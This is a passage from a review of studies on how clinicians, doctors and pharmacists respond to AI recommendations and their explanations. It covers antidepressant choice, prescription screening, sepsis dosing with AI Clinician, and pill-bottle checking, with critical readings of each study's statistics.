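The significant difference is between 0.262 and the 0.357 that clinicians scored unaided, so it combines the effect of a wrong recommendation with the effect of the explanation. The explanation's own effect is the difference between 0.262 and 0.298, the score for wrong recommendations without reasons. Chance could easily account for this difference of 0.036, because both scores have a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. The comparison with unaided decisions was more likely to reach significance because each clinician made five unaided decisions but saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation.

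The experiment therefore provides good evidence that wrong recommendations do harm, but only weak evidence that feature-based reasons add to that harm and no evidence that they protect against it.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature-based explanation did badly because it contained so little and was easy to absorb. Another possibility is that the rules of thumb could alert a reader to a bad choice because they covered reasons against a drug as well as for it, whereas a list of items that contributed to a recommendation mostly supports it. The scores fit this explanation (0.327 against 0.262), but this difference, too, may be due to chance.

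Participants' impressions were a poor guide to whether they had decided well. Their average confidence stayed between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5 whether the recommendation was right, wrong or absent. They rated right recommendations slightly more useful than wrong ones (3.52 versus 3.40). Among the wrong recommendations, they rated those with feature-based reasons most useful, although they made their worst decisions with these. However, the usefulness ratings for the different explanations were too close to rank.

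### The clinicians who knew most about machine learning

Jacobs and colleagues also asked participants how familiar they were with machine learning. Those who answered "not at all" chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who answered "extremely". Participants who were more familiar with machine learning were more confident and rated the software as more useful, but they were less accurate.

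These results do not show that experts in machine learning are better at judging the software's advice. The software was right far more often than the clinicians were, so ignoring it tended to lower their accuracy. Familiarity with machine learning was also only weakly correlated with accuracy (−0.188), accounting for less than 4% of the variation in scores.

The 5% is suspiciously low. Someone picking at random from the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. A psychiatrist who ignored the screen but knew the field should do better, because most of the recommended drugs were the specialists' first choices. Either these participants were deliberately avoiding the recommended drug, or some of them were clicking through the survey to get the $20 gift card. One in five participants claimed to be extremely familiar with machine learning, which is a lot for psychiatrists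 recruited through social media in 2019. The finding needs to be replicated with a test of what participants know before anyone designs training around it.

### Four kinds of explanation in prescription screening

Naiseh and colleagues made this comparison for prescription screening in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, published in January 2023. The figures here come from Naiseh's 2021 thesis. The 41 participants, 26 doctors and 15 pharmacists, came from three UK organisations. As in the think-aloud sessions, each participant screened ten invented prescriptions and saw every condition twice, once with a correct recommendation and once with a wrong one. This time, a condition with no explanation replaced the confidence explanation.

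After every prescription, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the system, how much they could rely on it and how sound its knowledge was. Naiseh also counted how often they agreed with the recommendation and how often their final decision was correct. Few experiments in this field report both counts for the same decisions, although the two together are more informative than either alone.

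With counterfactual explanations, for example, participants agreed with 57 of 82 recommendations and decided correctly 60 times. Half of the recommendations were right, so participants must have followed 38 of the 41 right ones and 19 of the 41 wrong ones. The same arithmetic gives the middle columns of this table.

| Explanation | Felt understandable (1 to 5) | Followed right recommendations | Followed wrong recommendations | Correct decisions |
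|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | about 60% | about 40% | 60% |
| Global | 2.15 | 93% | 49% | 72% |
| Local | 2.36 | 90% | 49% | 71% |
| Example-based | 3.38 | 90% | 46% | 72% |
| Counterfactual | 3.65 | 93% | 46% | 73% |

Participants found counterfactual and example-based explanations much clearer than the two charts, but this made almost no difference to their decisions. The best and worst kinds of explanation differed by two correct decisions out of 82. Reliability ratings did not differ by kind either, although participants judged the software's knowledge to be sounder when it gave counterfactuals.

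People may have liked the mock-up's counterfactuals because they could easily check them against a protocol. One read, in effect, that the software had rejected a prescription because the patient's count of platelets, which help blood to clot, was 60, and that it would have confirmed the prescription at 75 or above. A screener who knows the limit in her hospital's protocol can see immediately whether the model is using the same one. But participants also noticed that changing one blood value and nothing else may describe a patient who could not exist. Example-based explanations reminded one participant of how clinicians reason in practice, yet he said "it is not a proper explanation" because it did not link the patient to the decision. Others wanted to know how the software defined similarity and to choose which features it should match.

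Naiseh and colleagues warn in their published highlights that explanations in general can introduce over-reliance. The thesis bases this on participants' agreement with the recommendations, which rose from 50% without explanations to around 70% with them. But most of the extra agreement was with correct recommendations. Participants followed about 60% of correct recommendations without an explanation and more than 90% with one, while the share of incorrect recommendations they followed rose from about 40% to 48%. Naiseh found no significant difference in mistakes on incorrect recommendations, and each condition had only 41 of these, so the increase could be due to chance.

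The experiment does show that explanations were a poor safeguard. Practitioners who screened prescriptions for a living still accepted nearly half of the wrong recommendations when shown an explanation. Naiseh attributes this to fast, habitual thinking. He did not measure how participants were thinking, but their pace is consistent with this, since they finished all ten cases in 15 to 20 minutes.

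The gain on right recommendations deserves more attention than it has received, but also some suspicion. The researchers prepared the explanations themselves instead of using a model's, and reasons written by people who know the right answer may be more convincing when the recommendation is right. A real model's explanations may not differ in this way. The figures for decisions without explanations, the baseline for every claim of improvement, also contain an error somewhere. They don't correspond to whole numbers of prescriptions, and the thesis gives correct decisions in that condition a standard deviation of 0.793, when the maximum for a right-or-wrong outcome is about 0.5.

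Suppose the software were better, with 85 of 100 recommendations right, and practitioners behaved as they did here. Taken at face value, the results imply that they would make about 86 correct decisions with explanations and 60 without. That is a large benefit, but they would make 85 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation unread.

Jacobs and colleagues saw no such gain. When the recommendation was right, their clinicians did no better with reasons than without. The tasks may explain the difference. When a platelet count rules out a prescription, there is one correct answer, and an explanation that cites the count can be enough to establish it. But a patient with depression may have several reasonable options, and a psychiatrist who favours one drug won't switch because of four items from the history.

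The two UK studies should not count as independent evidence, because their participants probably overlap. Sixteen of the 41 practitioners gave interviews after the experiment, and the thesis quotes some of the same remarks, including the one about tumour size, in its account of the think-aloud sessions.

### Preference and influence

Researchers often ask clinicians which explanation they value, which is easier than testing which one helps. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 hospital nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation from a working model that predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Local feature importance did best on every measure: trust in the model, understanding of the model, understanding of the explanation, and influence on which facts about the patient the clinicians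 considered most important.

That reverses the order in the UK experiment, where participants found counterfactuals clearer than local charts. But the two studies used very different counterfactuals. Naiseh's changed a single blood value, while those in the American study changed three to five measurements at once, so a clinician might have to imagine the same patient with a slower pulse, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure. The term "counterfactual" describes how the software builds an explanation and gives little indication of how hard the result is to read. A hospital can't use a ranking like this to choose a kind of explanation without looking at the actual screen.

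The study by Brown and colleagues does not show whether any of the explanations improved care. All five patients in the study were at high risk, and an expert had checked that they appeared to be. The model was never wrong in a way that participants could catch, so higher trust was always appropriate. The same increase in trust would be a fault in a study that included false alarms.

Influence has a similar weakness as an outcome. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) measured it among healthcare assistants, nurses and doctors using the "weight of advice". This is the fraction of the gap between a participant's first estimate and the software's that the participant closes after seeing the software's estimate. If a nurse first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the software puts it at 60% and she moves to 40%, the weight is 0.5.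 Participants gave the software's advice more weight when it came with an explanation.

The weight is 0.5 whether the patient's true risk is 60% or 10%, although the nurse's estimate has improved in the first case and worsened in the second. The measure is useful where nobody can agree on a right answer, which is one reason researchers have studied sepsis treatment through changes in dose. But an explanation that increases the weight of every piece of advice equally makes the software more persuasive without helping anyone judge it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions and explanations, and described the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions as poorly understood.

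### A trial with real patients

Unlike these experiments, the PETRUSHKA trial involved patients who took the medicine. According to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026), it is the first trial to show that a clinical prediction tool works in mental health. The tool combines facts such as age, sex and severity of symptoms with the patient's preferences, especially about side effects, to help the patient and clinician choose an antidepressant together. The trial compared the tool with standard care, meaning the clinician's own decision, according to its entry in ISRCTN, a public registry of clinical studies.

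The researchers randomised 540 adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK, mainly to test whether patients would stay on their drug. After eight weeks, 17% of patients treated with the help of the PETRUSHKA tool had stopped taking their drug, compared with 27% in the other group. Fewer also stopped because of side effects (9% compared with 16%).

The evidence that patients in the PETRUSHKA group felt better is weaker than the evidence that they were more likely to stay on their antidepressant. At 24 weeks, they reported milder depression, averaging 7.1 on a 27-point questionnaire against 9.2 in the other group. But fewer than half of the patients in each group contributed to that comparison, and they knew which treatment they had received. Psychiatric News' *Patients are more likely to continue antidepressants chosen by a decision support* adds that assessors who did not know which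 group a patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks. Staying on the drug matters because people often stop taking an antidepressant before it has had time to work.

This standard of success differs from the one Jacobs and colleagues used, in which specialists judged which drug was best on paper. A patient who dreads gaining weight may stop taking that drug within a month and do better on the specialists' second choice. A tool that includes questions about side effects can take this into account. Measuring agreement with an expert panel may therefore understate or overstate what decision support can do.

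The PETRUSHKA trial did not measure the effect of explanations. Patients in the PETRUSHKA group got a recommendation, questions about what mattered to them and a conversation with their clinician, while the comparison group got none of this from the tool. Any part of the package could have produced the benefit. Patients may have continued treatment because the drug suited them better, or because they had helped to choose it. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told the medical news site HCPLive (2026) that people should not automatically trust any kind of tool, and that predictions may not hold for patients unlike those whose data were used to build the model.

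To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would have to give both groups the same tool and show the reasons to only one of them. If reasons accounted for 3 of the 10 percentage points, so that 17% of patients stopped with them and 20% without, a trial would need roughly 5,200 patients to detect the difference reliably, almost ten times as many as PETRUSHKA enrolled.

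## Intensive care doctors dosing sepsis patients with AI advice

An intensive care doctor treating sepsis has to choose doses and may change them within the hour, whereas a psychiatrist choosing an antidepressant picks from a list and can wait weeks to see whether the drug works. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, so the organs get too little blood. Doctors raise it mainly with fluid through a drip, which fills the blood vessels, and vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow them.

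Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can overload a weak heart. The usual guideline is to start with about 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight, roughly two litres for a 70 kg adult, and to add a vasopressor if the blood pressure stays low. After that, doses are largely a matter of judgement. Doctors often disagree, and nobody can find out afterwards how a patient would have done on a different dose. Researchers studying AI advice in sepsis therefore can't mark answers right or wrong as easily as they could when a platelet count determined the right answer. Some have measured how much the advice changes the dose, and others have tested advice so extreme that almost any doctor would call it dangerous.

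### How AI Clinician chooses a dose

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn better doses from old patient records. They trained it on data from 17,083 patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The software divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and uses more than 40 measurements to sort each block into one of 750 groups, or "states". For each state, it compares 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with five levels of each.

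The comparison uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions that earns the most reward over time. Here the reward is survival. The software estimates each option's value, which is the reward expected from choosing it now and choosing well afterwards, and recommends the option with the highest value. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, a value of 60 corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of survival.

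The model's weak point is the old records it learned from. Doctors give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die anyway, so the drug can look harmful even when it helped. The model can correct for this only as far as its measurements capture how sick each patient was. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out that these measurements don't include a clinician's overall impression of the patient. In 2018, The Engineer reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the software would have recommended, but this may be because doctors and software agreed most often about the easier patients.

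*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether doctors respond differently to AI Clinician's advice when it comes with reasons. As reasons, the software listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for the state it had assigned. If the patient's heart rate was 118 and the state's average was 117, heart rate would rank high.

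A list like this helps to show why the software put the patient in that state, but not why patients in that state should receive that dose. It also leaves out how the patient differs from the state. She can match it closely on five measurements and differ sharply on several others, and those differences are the best sign that the recommendation may not suit her.

### The same shift with or without reasons

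The participants were 86 intensive care doctors, typically with 11 years of clinical experience. After four practice cases, each doctor set the next hour's fluid and vasopressor doses for 12 patients from a set of 24. For some patients, the doctors saw only the patient's data. For others, they also saw the spread of doses that earlier doctors had given in similar cases, the AI's recommended doses alone, or the AI's doses with the five measurements. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

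| Shown besides the patient's data | Shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | Time per case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI recommendation with reasons | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

Adding reasons made no noticeable difference to how far the doses moved. The recommendation itself did move them, but probably by less than the table shows. The shifts ignore direction, so doses 50 ml above and 50 ml below the unaided average both count as 50 ml. Two groups of doctors who saw the same information would still differ somewhat, and that difference would count as a shift. The 70 ml shift among doctors who saw their peers' doses was not statistically significant, so part of the 90 ml shift may also be ordinary disagreement. Comparing 90 ml with 85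 ml is fairer because both figures include the same kind of noise.

The explanations may have done so little partly because many doctors skipped them. Doctors took four seconds longer with explanations than without, a difference that chance could easily explain, and four seconds is hardly enough to read five measurements and check them against the chart. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go. They also report that several participants found the listed measurements physiologically implausible. This is understandable if they expected the list to explain why the dose was right, since it showed which values are typical of a group.

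Doctors' doses also varied more from one another when the AI recommended a higher dose than they would otherwise have given, and less when it recommended a lower one. The same happened when doctors saw their peers' doses. Part of the reason may be that a dose can't go below zero. A hospital that buys decision support to make treatment more uniform could therefore make it less uniform for patients the software recommends treating with higher doses than usual.

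Doctors' enthusiasm for AI and their years of experience were each at most very weakly related to how closely they followed the recommendation, so a hospital could not have identified the doctors most likely to follow it by asking about either.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The same Imperial group then moved from a laptop to a simulated intensive care room, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors treated six patients each. The doctor examined the patient, chose doses for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

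The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation called for a sharp increase in the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. Vasopressors narrow the blood vessels, so the heart has to pump against more resistance, which forces more blood back through the leak.

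Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% in the paper's abstract also includes cases in which the doctor asked for a second opinion without stopping the unsafe dose. Counting these as catches assumes that a senior colleague is available and notices the problem. Junior doctors would depend more on that colleague, since they asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

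One third of the recommendations in this study were unsafe, which would be intolerable in a working tool. If only 5 in 100 were unsafe and doctors reacted as they did in this study, they would stop about 4 of the 5 unsafe doses and about 28 of the 95 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose is not always a mistake in sepsis, because the doctor's own dose may be just as reasonable. But if the software's doses were better than the doctors', patients would lose much of the benefit.

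The doses are less reassuring than the 83%. Doctors changed the vasopressor by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. They changed fluid less after unsafe advice (40 ml per hour) than after safe advice (80 ml per hour). Festor and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between their own dose and the AI's that doctors closed, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor could therefore refuse to let the AI give a dangerous dose and still move her own prescription towards it. The doctors whose prescriptions moved most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of these changes.

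In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose, using arguments about the technology's benefits and limits and about the law. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had just stopped. The paper reports this as a 5% success rate, but only doctors who had stopped the unsafe dose could be talked into it. If 83% had stopped it, the two came from about 32 doctors, or roughly 6%. Two doctors are too few to show how often this would happen on a ward, where a nurse may know the patient better than the doctor does and is often right to object.

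### Where the doctors looked

The doctors also wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. The analysis appeared in 2024. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. The screen showed four explanations around the recommendation:

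- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had influenced the model most

Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues found no evidence that doctors relied more on explanations when the advice was unsafe.

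The study could easily have missed such an effect, as the researchers acknowledge. Fixations on the explanations rose by about 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen. Judging by the published margins of error, a study of this size could reliably detect only a rise of about 40% or more. Attention to the explanations could therefore have risen in the same proportion as attention to the whole screen without reaching significance.

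A more serious problem is that each patient's four explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so reading them could not help a doctor tell which it was. The researchers kept them the same because varying their quality would have required more groups of doctors. The study therefore can't show whether a good explanation helps doctors reject bad advice. It can still show where doctors look for help, because each doctor saw each patient only once and could not have known that the explanations didn't change with the dose.

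The doctors also didn't look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice. This need not be automation bias, because they had already examined the patient and committed to a dose. If a doctor has just decided on 0.05 micrograms of noradrenaline and the screen recommends 0.5, she doesn't need an explanation to see that one of the doses is badly wrong. The doctors' final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from the safe ones.

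With a subtler error, such as a dose 50% too high, the doctor would be less likely to notice a conflict with her own estimate. She would need the chart or an explanation more, and would probably miss the error more often. The 83% is best read as the detection rate for gross errors by doctors who had no other patients waiting and had already decided on a dose.

The doctors may also have read the AI's output less intently than the clinical information. They blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output and 12 times while looking at the chart, monitor or patient, and people usually blink less when they concentrate. But the AI's output appeared on a large television, which is an unusual place to read medical advice, so the display may have caused the difference.

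### Taking part of the advice

Because the recommendation covers two treatments, a doctor can accept one and reject the other. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched clinicians do this with a version of AI Clinician that the researchers had rebuilt using newer records. The 24 participants, all from one American hospital system, thought aloud while treating four patients. They had no AI for the first patient and a plain recommendation for the second. For the third they also saw a feature importance chart, and for the fourth a chart comparing five possible treatments. The researchers chose moments when the software's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done.

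Seven participants ignored the advice throughout. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation whole, and two accepted at least part of every one. The remaining 12 took the parts they found convincing, which the researchers call negotiating. One agreed that the patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Another decided to start a vasopressor as recommended, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some.

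Clinicians also disputed the amounts. The software's middle level of fluid was only 75 ml over four hours, because its developers had set the levels by dividing up past doses, and patients had received little fluid in most four-hour blocks. "To me that's like sprinkling water on her," one participant said.

Explanations sometimes helped participants weigh the advice. One had wanted to restart a vasopressor, saw from the comparison chart that very few clinicians had done so for similar patients, and gave fluid instead. Another could not see from the feature importance chart why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, should lead to fluid rather than a vasopressor, and went against the advice. The chart couldn't have answered that question because, like the list in the Imperial experiment, it explained only how the software had assigned the patient to a state, and the software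 chose the treatment in a separate step. The participant had reasonably expected the chart to explain the recommendation.

Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, since these clinicians considered several reasonable treatments and used what they knew about the patient. But the model scores fluid and vasopressor doses as a pair. A clinician who follows the advice on fluid but leaves out the vasopressor has in effect chosen another of the 25 options, which the model may have scored much lower. The 2023 study could not show whether these compromises were good ones, because there was no agreed right answer.

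*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment by members of the same group, who gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases in late 2025. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the top rating. The advice came from a different model, which finds the 100 most similar past cases and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died. It had performed well on old records overall but poorly on complicated patients like these.

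Physicians who saw a single recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time. They clearly used their own judgement, because always following the recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians without any advice chose optimally 47.1% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that these doctors coped with poor advice, but not whether they would have done just as well without it.

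Physicians coped with poor recommendations partly by making small adjustments to them. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with one vasopressor instead of none, in 38.8% of decisions. Without advice, they chose those same treatments 25.5% of the time, although this difference could be due to chance. Treatments one step away were optimal far more often than those further away, but with only six patients, that may partly reflect where the best treatments happened to be. Physicians also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than they did without advice (26.8% against 8.0%), and they did not do so significantly less often when the recommendation was poor.

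Physicians who saw two or three options to consider made optimal choices only 47.9% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected this less prescriptive advice to protect physicians' judgement. Some physicians complained that the options pointed in opposite directions. The experiment varied the form of the advice but did not test reasons for it, so it can't show whether an explanation would have helped physicians make better adjustments.

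### Rated usefulness and actual behaviour

The sepsis researchers also asked clinicians how useful they found the AI or its explanations, but the answers poorly predicted what the clinicians did. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed a feature importance chart than when it gave a recommendation alone. They also said the version with the chart increased their confidence more. Yet they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whether or not they saw an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. The conditions came in a fixed order, so the ratings may have risen partly because participants got used to the tool.

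The doctors in the 2023 dosing experiment rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the recommendations any more closely. In the simulation suite, doctors rated the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings did not match how much they had looked at the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of using clinicians' own reports to judge explanations.

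They are right to be wary, but the missing correlations don't prove that the doctors misjudged themselves. A doctor can find an explanation useful without following the advice. If the list shows her that the software has assessed the patient incorrectly, she should rate the list highly and move away from the recommended dose. Doctors may also look longer at a confusing chart than at a clear one that is useful after a single glance.

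Clinicians can also rate a tool favourably even though it adds to their work. Participants in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* rated cases about one point harder on the seven-point scale with the comparison chart than with no AI. One said they spent mental energy guessing where the recommendations came from. That effort is worthwhile if it uncovers an error, but some of the clinicians who ignored the advice made the effort and ended up less confident in a decision they did not change.

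### The missing bedside results

Researchers at Imperial College London were already planning hospital trials when they announced AI Clinician in 2018. The registry entry for the college's *AI Clinician XP2* study describes a plan to run the software in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units, with 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. According to the trial directory MedPath, the doctors would say whether the recommended dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it.

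The study was due to finish in June 2023. Imperial College London last updated the entry in February of that year, and the study's status is now "unknown". No results appear to have been published by December 2026. More broadly, the 2026 review *From Protocols to Phenotypes* finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

Even a successful XP2 would have shown only that the software can run on a ward and how doctors respond to it. XP2's designers intended it to prepare for a large randomised trial, which would test whether patients do better.

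Bedside research would also let doctors check the advice in a way that the experiments did not. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* said they would next gather more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. The software had no such results, and its explanations could not supply them. A doctor who doubts a recommendation to give a litre of fluid can use these tests before giving it.

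## Pharmacists checking filled bottles with an AI that shows its uncertainty

After staff have filled a prescription, a pharmacist usually checks that the pills in the bottle match the label. Unlike prescription screening, this check doesn't assess whether the drug is right for the patient. Researchers at the University of Michigan have used it in controlled trials with licensed pharmacists. Every bottle had a known right answer, unlike a sepsis dose, and the researchers made sure that some of the AI's advice was wrong.

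In focus groups that Zheng, Rowell and colleagues (2023) held for *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*, pharmacists described checking a filled bottle by opening it, rereading the label and comparing the pills with a reference picture. They had to do this under a heavy workload, with frequent interruptions and many pills of similar size.

### Four ticks and a bar chart

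In the Michigan experiments, pharmacists compared a reference picture of the correct pill with a photograph of the filled bottle, then clicked "accept" or "reject". The AI was an image classifier developed using more than 430,000 photographs taken at a mail-order pharmacy. It identified the product in the bottle, and the software checked whether it matched the label.

Pharmacists who got bare advice saw a box each for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting it). Four green ticks meant "accept", and any red cross meant "reject". The researchers call this version "black-box", although a cross next to "imprint" shows the pharmacist where to look.

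The other version added a chart of the model's uncertainty. To make it, the software ran each photograph through the network 50 times, switching off a different random set of connections each time. Each run gave a probability for the product the model had named. The chart showed a single tall green bar if all 50 probabilities were close to 100%, and a spread of shorter bars in several colours if, for example, some were 90% and others 40%.

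This confidence explanation is easy to misread. The green bar may show that the model is almost certain the bottle contains a different drug from the one on the label, which is a reason to reject the bottle. In one of the team's papers, the probabilities refer to the product the model has named, but in another they are the likelihood that this product matches the label. The pharmacist who thought 44% certainty was a good value had also been given a percentage without a clear statement of what it measured. Here, the ticks and crosses at least showed whether the advice was to accept or reject the bottle.

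### One experiment, three papers

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) report the main results in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty American pharmacists took part online between January and May 2023, each checking 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. The researchers randomly assigned 15 to see the AI's advice alone and 15 to see it with the uncertainty chart.

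Of the 100 bottles in the AI block, 76 contained the right pills and 24 the wrong ones. The AI approved 60 of the correctly filled bottles and rejected 16. It rejected 22 of the bottles with the wrong pills and approved 2. Its recommendation was therefore correct for 82 bottles, but the team usually gives its accuracy as 79%, which is how often it identified the pills correctly. The difference comes from three bottles of wrong pills that the AI misidentified but still rejected. The model is normally right about 98.5% of the time, but the researchers selected extra errors so that pharmacists would see enough of them in an hour.

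Two more papers cover the same 30 pharmacists. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed where the pharmacists looked, and *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) analysed how much they trusted the AI. The three papers can help explain one another, but they don't count as three separate confirmations.

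### Approving a wrong drug and rejecting a right one

In this task, a pharmacist can err by approving a bottle with the wrong pills, which may harm a patient, or by rejecting a bottle with the right pills, which leads to a needless double-check. The table gives the share of bottles on which pharmacists made each error.

| Bottle and advice | Pharmacist's error | No AI | Bare advice | Advice with uncertainty |
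|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI rejects | Approving | 18.8% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| Wrong pills, AI approves | Approving | 18.8% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Right pills, AI approves | Rejecting | 5.4% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Right pills, AI rejects | Rejecting | 5.4% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

The "no AI" column is only a rough baseline because that block used different photographs, and its wrong bottles may have been unusually hard to catch. Pharmacists working alone caught 81% of them, while people in an earlier simulation caught between 88% and 94%, according to Lester, Li and colleagues (2021) in *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*.

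Lester and colleagues describe the uncertainty chart as a safeguard against bad advice to approve a wrong drug (second row of the table), but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Each pharmacist checked only two such bottles, and the group with the chart caught 25 out of 30, while the group with bare advice caught 23. Kim and colleagues also report that the chart showed high certainty when the AI approved the wrong pills, so it gave no warning in these cases.

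The first row, where the AI was right to reject the bottle, offers better evidence. Pharmacists who saw only the AI's advice overruled it and approved about 27 of 330 wrong bottles, compared with about 13 of 330 for those who also saw the chart. The chart showed a spread of colours for 16 of these 22 bottles. Pharmacists seem to have taken the model's uncertainty as another reason to be careful with the bottle. One said, "As soon as the uncertainty plot became red and yellow, I slowed down."

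Pharmacists with the chart also rejected more of the bottles that the AI had correctly approved, about 53 of 900 compared with 7 of 900 for those who saw only the AI's advice. Lester and colleagues think the chart introduced doubt, but for these bottles it always showed a solid green bar. If the chart was responsible, seeing uncertainty about other bottles must have made pharmacists doubt these too. A few unusually cautious pharmacists in a group of 15 could also have produced the difference.

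When the AI rejected a right bottle, the chart reduced needless double-checks from about 45 to 33 out of 240. But these bottles were much less common than the right bottles the AI approved. Across all bottles, the group with the chart approved about 16 fewer wrong bottles, the more dangerous error, than the group with bare advice, and rejected about 34 more right ones. Overall accuracy was therefore slightly higher with bare advice (94.2%) than with the chart (93.1%), and it was 91.3% without AI.

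Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common wrong bottles are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 bottles are wrong, the AI has its normal accuracy and pharmacists react as they did in the trial. With bare advice, they would miss about 8 wrong bottles and needlessly reject about 110 right ones. With the chart, they would miss about 4 and needlessly reject about 600, which is more than 100 extra double-checks for each additional wrong bottle caught. Without AI, they would miss 19 and needlessly reject about 530. The chart would therefore add little work compared with an unaided check, but a lot compared with bare advice. Pharmacists would probably reject fewer bottles if they knew that only one in a hundred was wrong, so the gap might be smaller in practice.

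### Quicker decisions and longer looks

Pharmacists who saw the chart also decided faster than those who saw the advice alone. They took 5.4 seconds rather than 6.3 when the AI correctly rejected a bottle, and 7.6 seconds rather than 9.3 when it wrongly rejected one. The chart may have made decisions easier, but the advice-only group was also older, with an average age of 43 compared with 36, and five of them had worked for more than 20 years, compared with one in the chart group. With only 15 people in each group, age could account for some of the difference in speed.

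The eye-tracking results, however, seem to favour bare advice over the chart. Using the pharmacists' webcams, Tsai and colleagues found that the pharmacists typically looked at the filled bottle for 0.92 seconds when they had the chart and 0.80 seconds when they had bare advice or no AI. Tsai and colleagues interpret the longer looks as extra mental effort and prefer the simpler display. Lester and colleagues, who studied the same pharmacists and were largely the same team, prefer the chart because it prevented more of the dangerous errors.

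The longer looks are not necessarily a drawback, since a pharmacist who looks at the pills again because the chart is full of colours is verifying the advice. The extra 0.12 seconds is tiny compared with the total decision time, and this group still finished sooner.

Pharmacists spent longer on the filled bottle when the AI was wrong (1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81 seconds). They may have noticed that something was wrong, but the photographs the model misidentified were probably also harder for people. In a later dataset from the same team, 93% of the model's errors involved two products of the same colour and shape.

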